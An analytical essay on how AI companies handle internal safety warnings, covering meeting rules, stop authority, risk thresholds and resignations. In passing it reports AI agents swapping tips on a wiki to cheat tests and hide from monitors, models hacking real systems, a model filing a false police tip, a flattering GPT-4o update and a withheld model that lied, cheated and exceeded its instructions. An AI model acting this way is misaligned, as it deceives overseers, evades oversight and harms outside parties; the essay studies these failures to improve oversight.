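Complaints about OpenAI's security predate the models involved in the breach. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One hurried release can't explain several years of warnings, but a company that is always preparing the next release might treat security the same way each time. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, took roughly that view in the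 *Times*, saying OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about strengthening its systems.

### Were employees afraid?

The best evidence of pressure to keep quiet comes from a different incident. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming as another message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site.

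Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees had accused executives. Their accusation was also about telling the public, and employees may be free to warn their bosses about something they are forbidden to mention to a reporter.

The wiki could still matter for the Hugging Face timeline. If the visitors were OpenAI staff and came before 5 July, some people at the company already knew that its agents were leaving each other messages on a public website, while those repairing the server didn't realize what the internal message board meant. Staff would also have shut down one message board without the company learning to look for others.

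Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, described a more open company. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the three were dismissed. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the breach. OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). They had an interest in contrasting the old culture with their own treatment, but angry former employees could more easily have claimed that the company had always silenced them. Their letter is therefore evidence against fear as the main reason the warnings of May and June did not lead to action.

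Outsiders haven't been able to check much of this. The independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined the agents, not the staff who watched them. Nolan reports that OpenAI also limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, which left out the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June.

### When testers had only a feeling

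A little over a year before the breach, OpenAI had overruled a much vaguer warning. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after a few days.

According to OpenAI's own account from May 2025, automated tests of the update looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so the testers had no numbers to support their concern. The company considered holding the update back but released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

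By this account, the testers spoke up, the people in charge heard them, and someone weighed their unease against the figures and made a decision, so this wasn't conflict avoidance. The testers had only an impression to set against the numbers supporting a release, much as Boisjoly, the night before Challenger's launch, could say that cold made the seals worse but not by how much.

The numbers were also poor at detecting this particular fault. People tend to like flattery, at least at first, so a trial that asks which version they prefer can reward the behavior that bothers the testers. Suppose that 55% of users prefer the new version, and a third of those do so because it flatters them. Without that third, the new version would have about 37% against 45% for the old one. These figures are invented, as OpenAI published no such breakdown. A larger trial would have measured users' overall preference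 more precisely, but not their reasons for it.

Release pressure may have played a part, but what OpenAI describes could have happened without it. Someone with no deadline could also have trusted good test results over a few testers' impressions. Afterwards OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even if nobody could measure them precisely and the other results looked good. That would have helped the GPT-4o testers, but the promise was about launches, and the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach were internal. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there would have been no launch to block.

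### Anthropic's false police tip

In the weeks after the breach, OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Similar failures under different leaders make it less likely that any one chief executive's personality explains them.

In one of its later disclosures, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July 2026 to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the incident, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

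The case differs from OpenAI's because no employee is known to have seen the tip and warned a superior during those weeks. If nobody noticed it, leaders had no concern to avoid or overrule, and employees couldn't have escalated it however safe they felt. If an employee noticed it and said nothing, it would be a case of silence. If an employee told a manager and then waited while the company discussed what to tell the police, it would look more like postponement.

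The two months could include both a delay in discovering the tip and a delay in reporting it. If Anthropic spent most of that time discovering the tip, the remedy would be better monitoring, or regular reviews of test logs like the reviews of medical records that caught unreported harm in hospitals. If most of the delay came after the discovery, better monitoring would have saved very little time, and someone should have had a deadline for calling the police.

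## Meeting rules that bring disagreement into the open

A company can make objecting a normal part of its meetings, so that disagreement doesn't depend on the head of safety starting a quarrel or the chief executive inviting one. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on students and managers solving invented problems.

### Giving someone the job of objecting

In devil's advocacy, half of a group drafts a plan and writes down the assumptions behind it. The other half criticizes the plan without proposing another. The first half then revises it, and the two halves repeat these steps until both can accept the plan. In dialectical inquiry, the other half instead writes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The two halves then debate which assumptions are true and write a joint plan.

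Suppose an AI company plans a release on the assumption that its network filter keeps models offline during tests. A devil's advocate would look for flaws in that assumption. Under dialectical inquiry, a second team would make a release plan that assumes the filter leaks.

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with discussion aimed at consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to work together again. A chief executive who judges meetings by the mood afterwards will therefore prefer consensus, even if it leads to worse decisions.

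The difference may arise partly because consensus groups make poor use of what their members know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with what its members produced alone. Groups that used either form of structured argument did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

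It is less clear which of the two methods is better. In an experiment with 25 groups, *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than the other method, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. The case for using some kind of critic is stronger. Schwenk's 1990 review of the research, which De Dreu and Weingart cite, found that people judge better after hearing one.

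### Sincere dissenters do better

A devil's advocate may not believe the objection they raise, and listeners usually know it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this matters, in an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive and read other people's arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one person argued for a much higher sum than the rest. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were the same in both cases.

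*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. That experiment did not establish what the advocate really thought, so the 2001 study tested an advocate who privately agreed with the assigned position, one who privately disagreed with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. It also assessed the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. A sincere dissenter was more effective than all three advocates, including the one who believed in the assigned position.

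An assigned advocate is thus better than no dissenter, but worse than a colleague who actually disagrees. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers. It examined whether three-person groups searched mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Genuine disagreement among the members counteracted this bias better than an assigned advocate did. If the head of safety already opposes a release, the chief executive should ask for that objection rather than appoint someone from marketing to come up with one.

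### Assuming that the project has failed

A premortem lets people raise concerns without opposing the plan. In the procedure described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader announces that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons why, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason has been read. An engineer can say "the filter leaked and nobody noticed" without accusing anyone, because everyone has been asked to explain the failure.

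Klein's case rests on experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. Collins's *The premortem* quotes his claim that imagining an event as already over improves people's ability to identify correct reasons for it by 30%. That claim goes further than the experiments, which measured the number and kind of reasons people gave but not whether the reasons were right. People gave more reasons when they thought of the outcome as certain, and it made little difference whether the outcome was in the past or the future.

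In a later test, Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a swine flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. But when the students then thought of solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. That may be reasonable if the solutions are good, but in a company it could also mean that people leave the meeting reassured by fixes that nobody has made yet.

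### Leaders who talk less

The simplest of these rules is that leaders wait before giving their opinion. *The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups* (Anderson and Balzer, 1991) tested this with 19 teams that ran university residence halls. Some leaders gave their opinion right after presenting a problem, and others waited until later in the discussion. Teams whose leaders waited suggested significantly more solutions, and raters judged these solutions more feasible and more likely to be adopted.

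A better-known set of experiments comes from Tost, Gino and Larrick, in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*. They asked some team leaders to write a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, which made them feel more powerful. The teams then worked on problems that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. In a simulated climb of Mount Everest, these leaders took up about 33% of the talking time, compared with 19% for other leaders. Their teams also did worse in all three experiments:

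| Task | Leader made to feel powerful | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Everest climb: share of goals reached | 59% | 76% |
| Murder mystery: teams that named the culprit | 25% | 75% |
| Hiring: teams that chose the best candidate | 0% | 56% |
| Hiring, after a reminder to the leader | 60% | 50% |

The reminder told leaders that everyone had something unique to contribute and that hearing all views could be critical. After reading it, leaders who felt powerful talked no more than other leaders, and their teams did about as well. In the murder mystery, feeling powerful did no harm when the person had no "LEADER" name tag, apparently because teammates didn't let them dominate.

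These results need more caution than the size of the differences suggests. Each of the two hiring groups without a reminder had only nine teams, and the evidence that the reminder changed the outcome was weak by the usual statistical standard. The data are also in question. Lee, Mao and Paulus's *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino* reported that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after accusations of data fraud. She maintains her innocence and has sued the university, according to Poets & Quants' *After losing tenure francesco gino maintains her innocence* (2025). The accusations concerned other papers, but Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her co-authors to say who had handled the data in their joint work, lists her as involved in all three of these experiments. The project did not vet the answers. Anderson and Balzer's smaller study is therefore the safer support for asking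 leaders to wait.

Many organizations have people speak in order of rank, starting with the most junior. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani, 2001) uses a mathematical model to show that this isn't always best. People who want to look well informed may repeat what an earlier speaker said and withhold what they know, whether junior or senior people speak first. Collecting opinions in writing before anyone speaks avoids this problem. It also brings out facts that only one person knows, which groups tend to neglect. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an analysis of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, which found that the groups spent most of their time discussing information everybody already had.

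If the rule is only that the leader speaks last, a chief executive who avoids conflict can listen to everyone, say how valuable the discussion was, and close the meeting without taking a position. So the rule has to require the leader to speak last and then decide.

### How airlines taught crews to challenge the captain

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel several times but never said plainly that the plane had to land at once. It ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews more and train crews to be more assertive.

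The resulting training is called crew resource management. Crews learn to share information, divide up work and question each other, usually with practice in a flight simulator. One version gives a junior crew member four steps for challenging a senior, known as PACE. The engineer who saw a supposedly offline model fetch a web page could use them like this:

1. **Probe.** "Is this test supposed to have web access?"
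2. **Alert.** "It just fetched a public page, so the filter isn't working."
3. **Challenge.** "We need to stop this test now, before it reaches anything else."
4. **Emergency.** The engineer stops the test.

A junior moves to the next step if the previous one doesn't change what is happening, whether the captain says no or "good point, let's keep an eye on it." The first three steps therefore work well with a leader who avoids conflict. The fourth works only if the junior has authority to stop the work, as a copilot does by taking the controls. The engineer in the example can't end another team's test.

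The training changes how crews behave. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations in 2001 and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards. O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. Neither group could show that the training prevented accidents.

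That is partly because accidents are so rare. If an airline has one accident every four years on average and training halves the risk, its chance of four years without an accident rises from 37% to 61%. A clean record after the training would be encouraging, but the airline would have had a fair chance of one anyway. Aircraft, navigation and warning systems also improved over the same decades, so the long fall in accident rates isn't conclusive evidence that the training worked either.

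### A release meeting with written objections

An AI company could combine the better-supported of these methods without appointing a devil's advocate. Suppose that the model that fetched the web page is due for its release review on Monday:

1. By noon on Friday, everyone who tested the model or will vote on its release sends the meeting's secretary their strongest objection and the evidence for it. Anyone without an objection has to write that down too. Nobody sees the other replies.
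2. The secretary combines duplicates but doesn't reword anything, and gives each objection a short name. People may ask the secretary to leave their own names off the list.
3. At the meeting, someone reads out each objection and the person responsible for that part of the work answers it. Whoever raised it then says whether the answer addresses it, which is different from agreeing with it.
4. The chief executive speaks last and accepts or overrules each objection, or asks for specific evidence by a specific date.
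5. The secretary records the decisions and reasons and sends them to everyone who replied on Friday.

The record might look like this:

| Objection | Answer | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web access: the model got online in an offline test | Research blames the filter but hasn't reproduced the fault | Accepted. No release until another team has repeated the test with a repaired filter |
| Medical errors: 3 wrong doses in 200 questions | The model now on sale makes 7 | Overruled. Waiting would leave users with the worse model |
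| Long chats: the model seems "slightly off" after an hour | Nobody has measured this | Evidence needed. Two testers report by Thursday, and the release waits for them |

The third objection resembles the one OpenAI overruled before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Here, testers can put an objection on the list based on an impression, without numbers to support it. To overrule them, the chief executive would have to explain in writing why the impression wasn't enough.

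If the chief executive decides nothing, the release doesn't happen, but a test that is already running still needs its own rule.

### When the procedure becomes a ritual

A leader who dislikes arguments can adopt every one of these rules and still avoid the argument. The devil's advocate can be the same good-humored colleague each time, the premortem can take place after the company has told customers the launch date, and the third column of the record can fill up with "noted" and "team to monitor". Such a company may be worse off than one with no procedure, because it can point to the paperwork. The readiness reviews for Challenger also produced a lot of paperwork, but none of it was about the seals.

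Research gives this worry some support. In Nemeth's experiments, people sometimes heard a full set of counterarguments and became more convinced of their original opinion. Klein himself co-wrote a 2019 paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street, which Gandhi (2021) lists among the sources for later tests of the method. Helmreich and colleagues, who studied airline crews for many years, reported in 1999 that a small number of pilots rejected crew resource management and that others' attitudes slipped back over time, even with refresher courses.

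The experiments can't show how common such rituals are, because the researchers ran the procedure themselves. Every group also had to hand in an answer, so none of the experiments tested a chief executive who was free to put off the decision. Although they are good evidence that structured disagreement can improve a decision, they provide almost no evidence that it gets a reluctant leader to make one.

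Methods that depend on people taking part sincerely, such as devil's advocacy, are probably the easiest for an avoidant leader to turn into a formality. A dated decision with a reason attached is harder to fake, since the person who raised the objection can see whether the reason answers it. Someone outside the chief executive's chain of command could also draw 20 old objections at random and check what happened to them. If 15 were just marked "noted" and the releases went ahead, the meetings have become a formality. If the chief executive instead overruled those 15 with reasons that address them, the chief executive may be wrong about the risks but is not avoiding the argument.

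## Who can stop the work without the chief executive's agreement

Under all these meeting rules, the chief executive still makes the final decision. A company can also let other people stop the work, or agree in advance on events that will stop it, so that a warning has some effect even if the chief executive doesn't want to argue about it.

### A second route or a second decision-maker

Companies often respond to a lost warning by giving staff another way to report. Suppose that a warning goes through three managers who each pass on 80% of what they hear, so it reaches the chief executive with a probability of about 0.51. The company then adds a hotline that is equally reliable and doesn't involve those managers. The chance that at least one route delivers the warning is

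**1 − (1 − 0.51)² = 0.76**

But if the chief executive acts on only 30% of warnings, the chance of action rises from 15% to just 23%. Adding more routes to the chief executive can't raise it above 30%.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|
| One route to the chief executive | 0.15 |
| Two routes to the chief executive | 0.23 |
| One route to the chief executive, one to a director who also acts on 30% of warnings | 0.28 |
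| One route to the chief executive, one to a director who acts on 70% | 0.46 |

Adding a second decision-maker who is just as reluctant to act helps a little, but most of the gain comes from adding someone more willing to act. The numbers are invented and assume that the two people decide independently. If the director phones the chief executive to ask whether the warning is serious and accepts the answer, the chief executive is again the only decision-maker.

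### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company can set a threshold by writing down that a certain test result stops the work until certain safeguards are in place. This lets people argue about when to stop before there is a model to release. If a model later crosses the threshold, the head of safety only has to show that it did. A chief executive who hates confrontation can point to the rule instead of personally refusing the head of research.

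OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" of models at its highest risk level, Critical, until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

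The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. OpenAI had already written in its May 2026 governance framework that it sometimes treats a model as having passed a threshold without direct evidence.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold, and many jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Other work on Astra continued where it met the new requirements. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according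 to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold made the work slower and more expensive but did not block the release, because the rule only requires a halt until the safeguards exist.

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face breach as another reason for the pauses, so they aren't clear evidence that the threshold works on its own. Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it accepts, often because the definitions rely on words like "severe". A leader can avoid an argument about such a rule by not classifying the test result.

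Thresholds also don't catch problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. People had to notice the failures and decide to suspend access.

### A written answer by a deadline

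The US State Department has had a duty to answer diplomats who dissent from its policies through its Dissent Channel since 1971. Its planning staff should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse. The government fell on 15 August, before the thirtieth working day, so a reply could have met the deadline and still come too late to be useful.

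The deadline therefore has to fit the danger. A company might allow an hour for a running test and two days for a release that can wait. The answer also has to contain a decision. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to give monthly updates on the investigation to employees who use their anonymous internal channel, but a developer could comply by writing "still under review" every month. The rule also needs a default, so that when the deadline passes without an answer, the test stops or the concern goes to the board even if the chief executive hasn't considered it.

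### Toyota's cord

At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a fault can start the process of stopping the line by pulling a cord, which lights a sign and brings over a team leader. If they fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station, the team leader cancels the alarm and the line keeps moving. The line stops unless the team leader cancels the alarm, and the worker doesn't have to prove anything.

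In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California, that had been notorious for poor quality. Under GM, workers had learned that the line must never stop. The new managers rehired many of the same people and gave them a cord they could pull to stop it, and the plant's cars were soon among the best from any GM factory. Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the way managers treated workers, so the improvement wasn't due to the cord alone.

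A right to stop work does little good if people don't recognize the danger. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop an unsafe job. On 20 April 2010 the crew saw a worrying pressure reading, accepted a mistaken explanation for it and carried on. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people.

OpenAI moved some way toward Toyota's system after the Hugging Face breach. Staff who are paged about the most severe monitoring alerts can end the experiment themselves. The company is also building software to end a test if nobody responds within a short time, so that the test doesn't keep running while everyone waits for someone else to look. But the power to end an experiment belongs to the staff who are paged, so an engineer on another team who sees in the log that a supposedly offline model has fetched a web page may still have to persuade one of them.

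### What became of NASA's technical authority

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended putting a separate group of engineers in charge of the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this group would be able to waive a requirement. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy could not have both managed Challenger's boosters and waived the constraint on their seals.

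NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to oversee particular systems. In 2006 it divided the authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, many of whom work at the same centers as the projects they check. These officials have a separate reporting chain from the projects and can appeal a disagreement up to NASA's administrator.

That June the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery. They thought foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank that NASA had not redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

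Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But the objection reached him without being softened and he overruled it openly, whereas the engineers' warnings about Challenger and Columbia never reached anyone at his level. The new arrangement ensured that the argument took place but did not let Scolese or O'Connor stop the launch, so it would help more with a leader who avoids arguments than with one who is willing to overrule people.

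### An officer who reports to the board

A safety officer who reports to the chief executive depends on that person for a budget, a salary and possibly a job. An officer who reports to the board is harder for the chief executive to sideline. The best evidence comes from banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better during the financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Cautious banks may have been more likely to have the officer report to the board, so the reporting line may not have caused the difference.

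An ombudsperson, who hears concerns in confidence, can also take them straight to the board. But like the guardians in English hospitals, an ombudsperson usually can't stop the work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar order for escalating outside evaluators' findings. A named senior employee would be formally accountable for responding. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, the worst would go to a government agency. The same order would suit employees' warnings if each step had a deadline.

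### Who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, he can also decide without the group, so it can't delay a release by taking its time. The board can reverse his decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI accepted the committee's power in 2025, when it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the terms of its restructuring.

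Altman left the committee in 2024, so it is formally an independent authority. But it can act only on the information it receives, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. When OpenAI announced the August 2026 pauses, it did not say that the committee had ordered any of them.

Employees who think OpenAI is breaking its framework can use its Raising Concerns Policy, which offers several channels, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. The escalation protocol OpenAI announced in August 2026 could do more to reduce indecision. It will list behaviors that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents, and the response required at each level of severity. If it works, staff would escalate the engineer's web page even if the team lead thought it was trivial.

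Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of responsible scaling officer. Under the 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was therefore checking research that he also helped to lead, an arrangement the Columbia board would not have considered independent.

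Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trust can change who supervises Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but electing new directors is a slow way to stop a training run. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers.

Google DeepMind has internal councils that review dangerous capabilities, and its chief executive answers to Google's management. Senior executives make the decisions under Meta's 2025 framework. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors can't easily overrule him.

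| Company | Who reviews the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or appointee | Board, including its safety committee |
| Anthropic | Safety staff and responsible scaling officer | Chief executive and that officer | Board, most of which the trust can elect |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Senior executives | Google's management and its parent's board |
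| Meta | Internal experts from several fields | Senior executives | In practice, Zuckerberg |

Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on "speak-up culture" in Stelling and colleagues' comparison. But hardly any company described a dedicated executive in charge of risk. The median score on that measure was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

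G42's scores show that a company can promise to protect people who speak up without describing anyone with independent power to act on what they report.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model was unusually deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The main improvement was supposed to be in tasks done without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so these faults affected what OpenAI most wanted to sell.

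*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that the decision to scrap the model came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision shows at least that people at OpenAI could find a fault, report it to someone with authority and get a decision before the launch.

It is harder to tell whether the company's structure led to the decision to hold the model back. Jain spoke of a "bar", so there was some standard, and in August OpenAI had started to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. But her explanation covered the model's faults, not whether the advisory group had recommended the decision, who made it, or whether that person could have waived the standard. OpenAI had also been publicly calling for slower AI development, so its leaders may have wanted to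 hold the model back anyway.

Even a leader who avoids conflict might have shelved the model, because releasing one that had deceived its testers, after a summer of incidents, would probably have caused a bigger quarrel. A case in which Altman wanted to release a model and the committee stopped him would be stronger evidence that the structure works.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related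 work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The training delay looks more like a choice by the leadership than the effect of a rule. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard than the company had at the time, so no threshold fixed in advance had stopped the training. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he had already argued for a slowdown in a September essay. In August, though, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios. Whether the company learned something in between or its leaders changed their minds, the leaders who raised the standard in November could later lower it.

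Outsiders can't easily check how much difference the delay made. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs and used the time for later stages of training. The transfer of 100 employees makes that less likely, because a company wouldn't need to move them just to fill a gap.

Amodei announced one rule that does work like a threshold, because it applies without anyone having to argue for it when training ends. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so its leaders can presumably end it.

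### False alarms and paralysis

One objection to letting many people stop the work is that they would block too many harmless tests for a company to do research. Suppose that ten people can each block a test, and that each wrongly objects to 5% of harmless tests. If they judge independently, together they will block about 40% of harmless tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The result is different if each person can pause a test for only four hours while someone competent looks at it. Out of 100 harmless tests that run for four days each, 40 would lose four hours, a total of 160 hours out of 9,600, or less than 2% of the time. But the company needs software that can resume a test where it left off, because otherwise a pause could wipe out three days of computing.

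When the four hours end, someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should have to decide whether the test resumes, and it should stay paused until they do. If it restarted by default, an avoidant leader could get rid of the objection just by waiting. The head of research will demand a decision while the test is paused, and usually has more influence than the engineer who raised the alarm.

If 39 out of 40 pauses are false alarms, people may also start to approve restarts without checking for a problem. When ten people can stop a test, each may leave it to the others, so every test still needs one named person on duty who is responsible for watching it.

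A long block on a release is more serious than a four-hour pause because it may keep a safer model from users who have a worse one, or cause customers to switch to a less careful competitor. That is a good reason to let many employees pause a test, but to reserve long blocks for a few people who have to explain them in writing.

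## Routes outside the company: resignation, open letters, whistleblower law and outside assessors

An employee who can't get a decision inside the company can resign, sign an open letter, report to the authorities or talk to an outside assessor. Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book gave researchers the idea of voice, was especially interested in how the option to leave affects it. He had noticed that Nigeria's railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, switched to trucks, so the railway's managers faced less pressure to improve.

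### What a resignation removes

When a safety researcher resigns, the public may take notice, but the company also loses someone who would probably have objected to the next problem. Suppose a safety team has ten members. Two are outspoken and each raise 60% of the faults they see, while the other eight each raise 10%. If all ten see a fault and decide independently whether to raise it, at least one will speak up about 93% of the time. That falls to 57% if the two outspoken members resign, but only to 91% if two of the quieter ones resign instead.

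A chief executive who hates arguments may even be relieved when a critic resigns, because the dispute ends without a decision. Hirschman mentioned Latin American rulers who encouraged their critics to go into exile. But staying doesn't guarantee influence either. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount.

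Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He complained publicly about "shiny products" and wrote that, after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, he had reached a breaking point. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Eleven days after Leike's posts, the company announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its members. The committee may already have been planned, so it isn't clear that the resignation led to it.

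The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger's estimate was personal, not the company's reply, and it doesn't address Coxon's charge of irresponsibility.

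By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). More controls don't necessarily repair a culture, because staff may still be unsure whether anyone will settle a disagreement.

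These departures are weak evidence of conflict avoidance. Leike's leaders had evidently heard his objections, and the public criticisms by Coxon and Robinson were too broad to show what happened to any one warning. Many resignations have this problem. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week that February, for varying reasons. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page letter with footnotes, warning that "the world is in peril". Readers can't tell from that warning which test or release to ask about.

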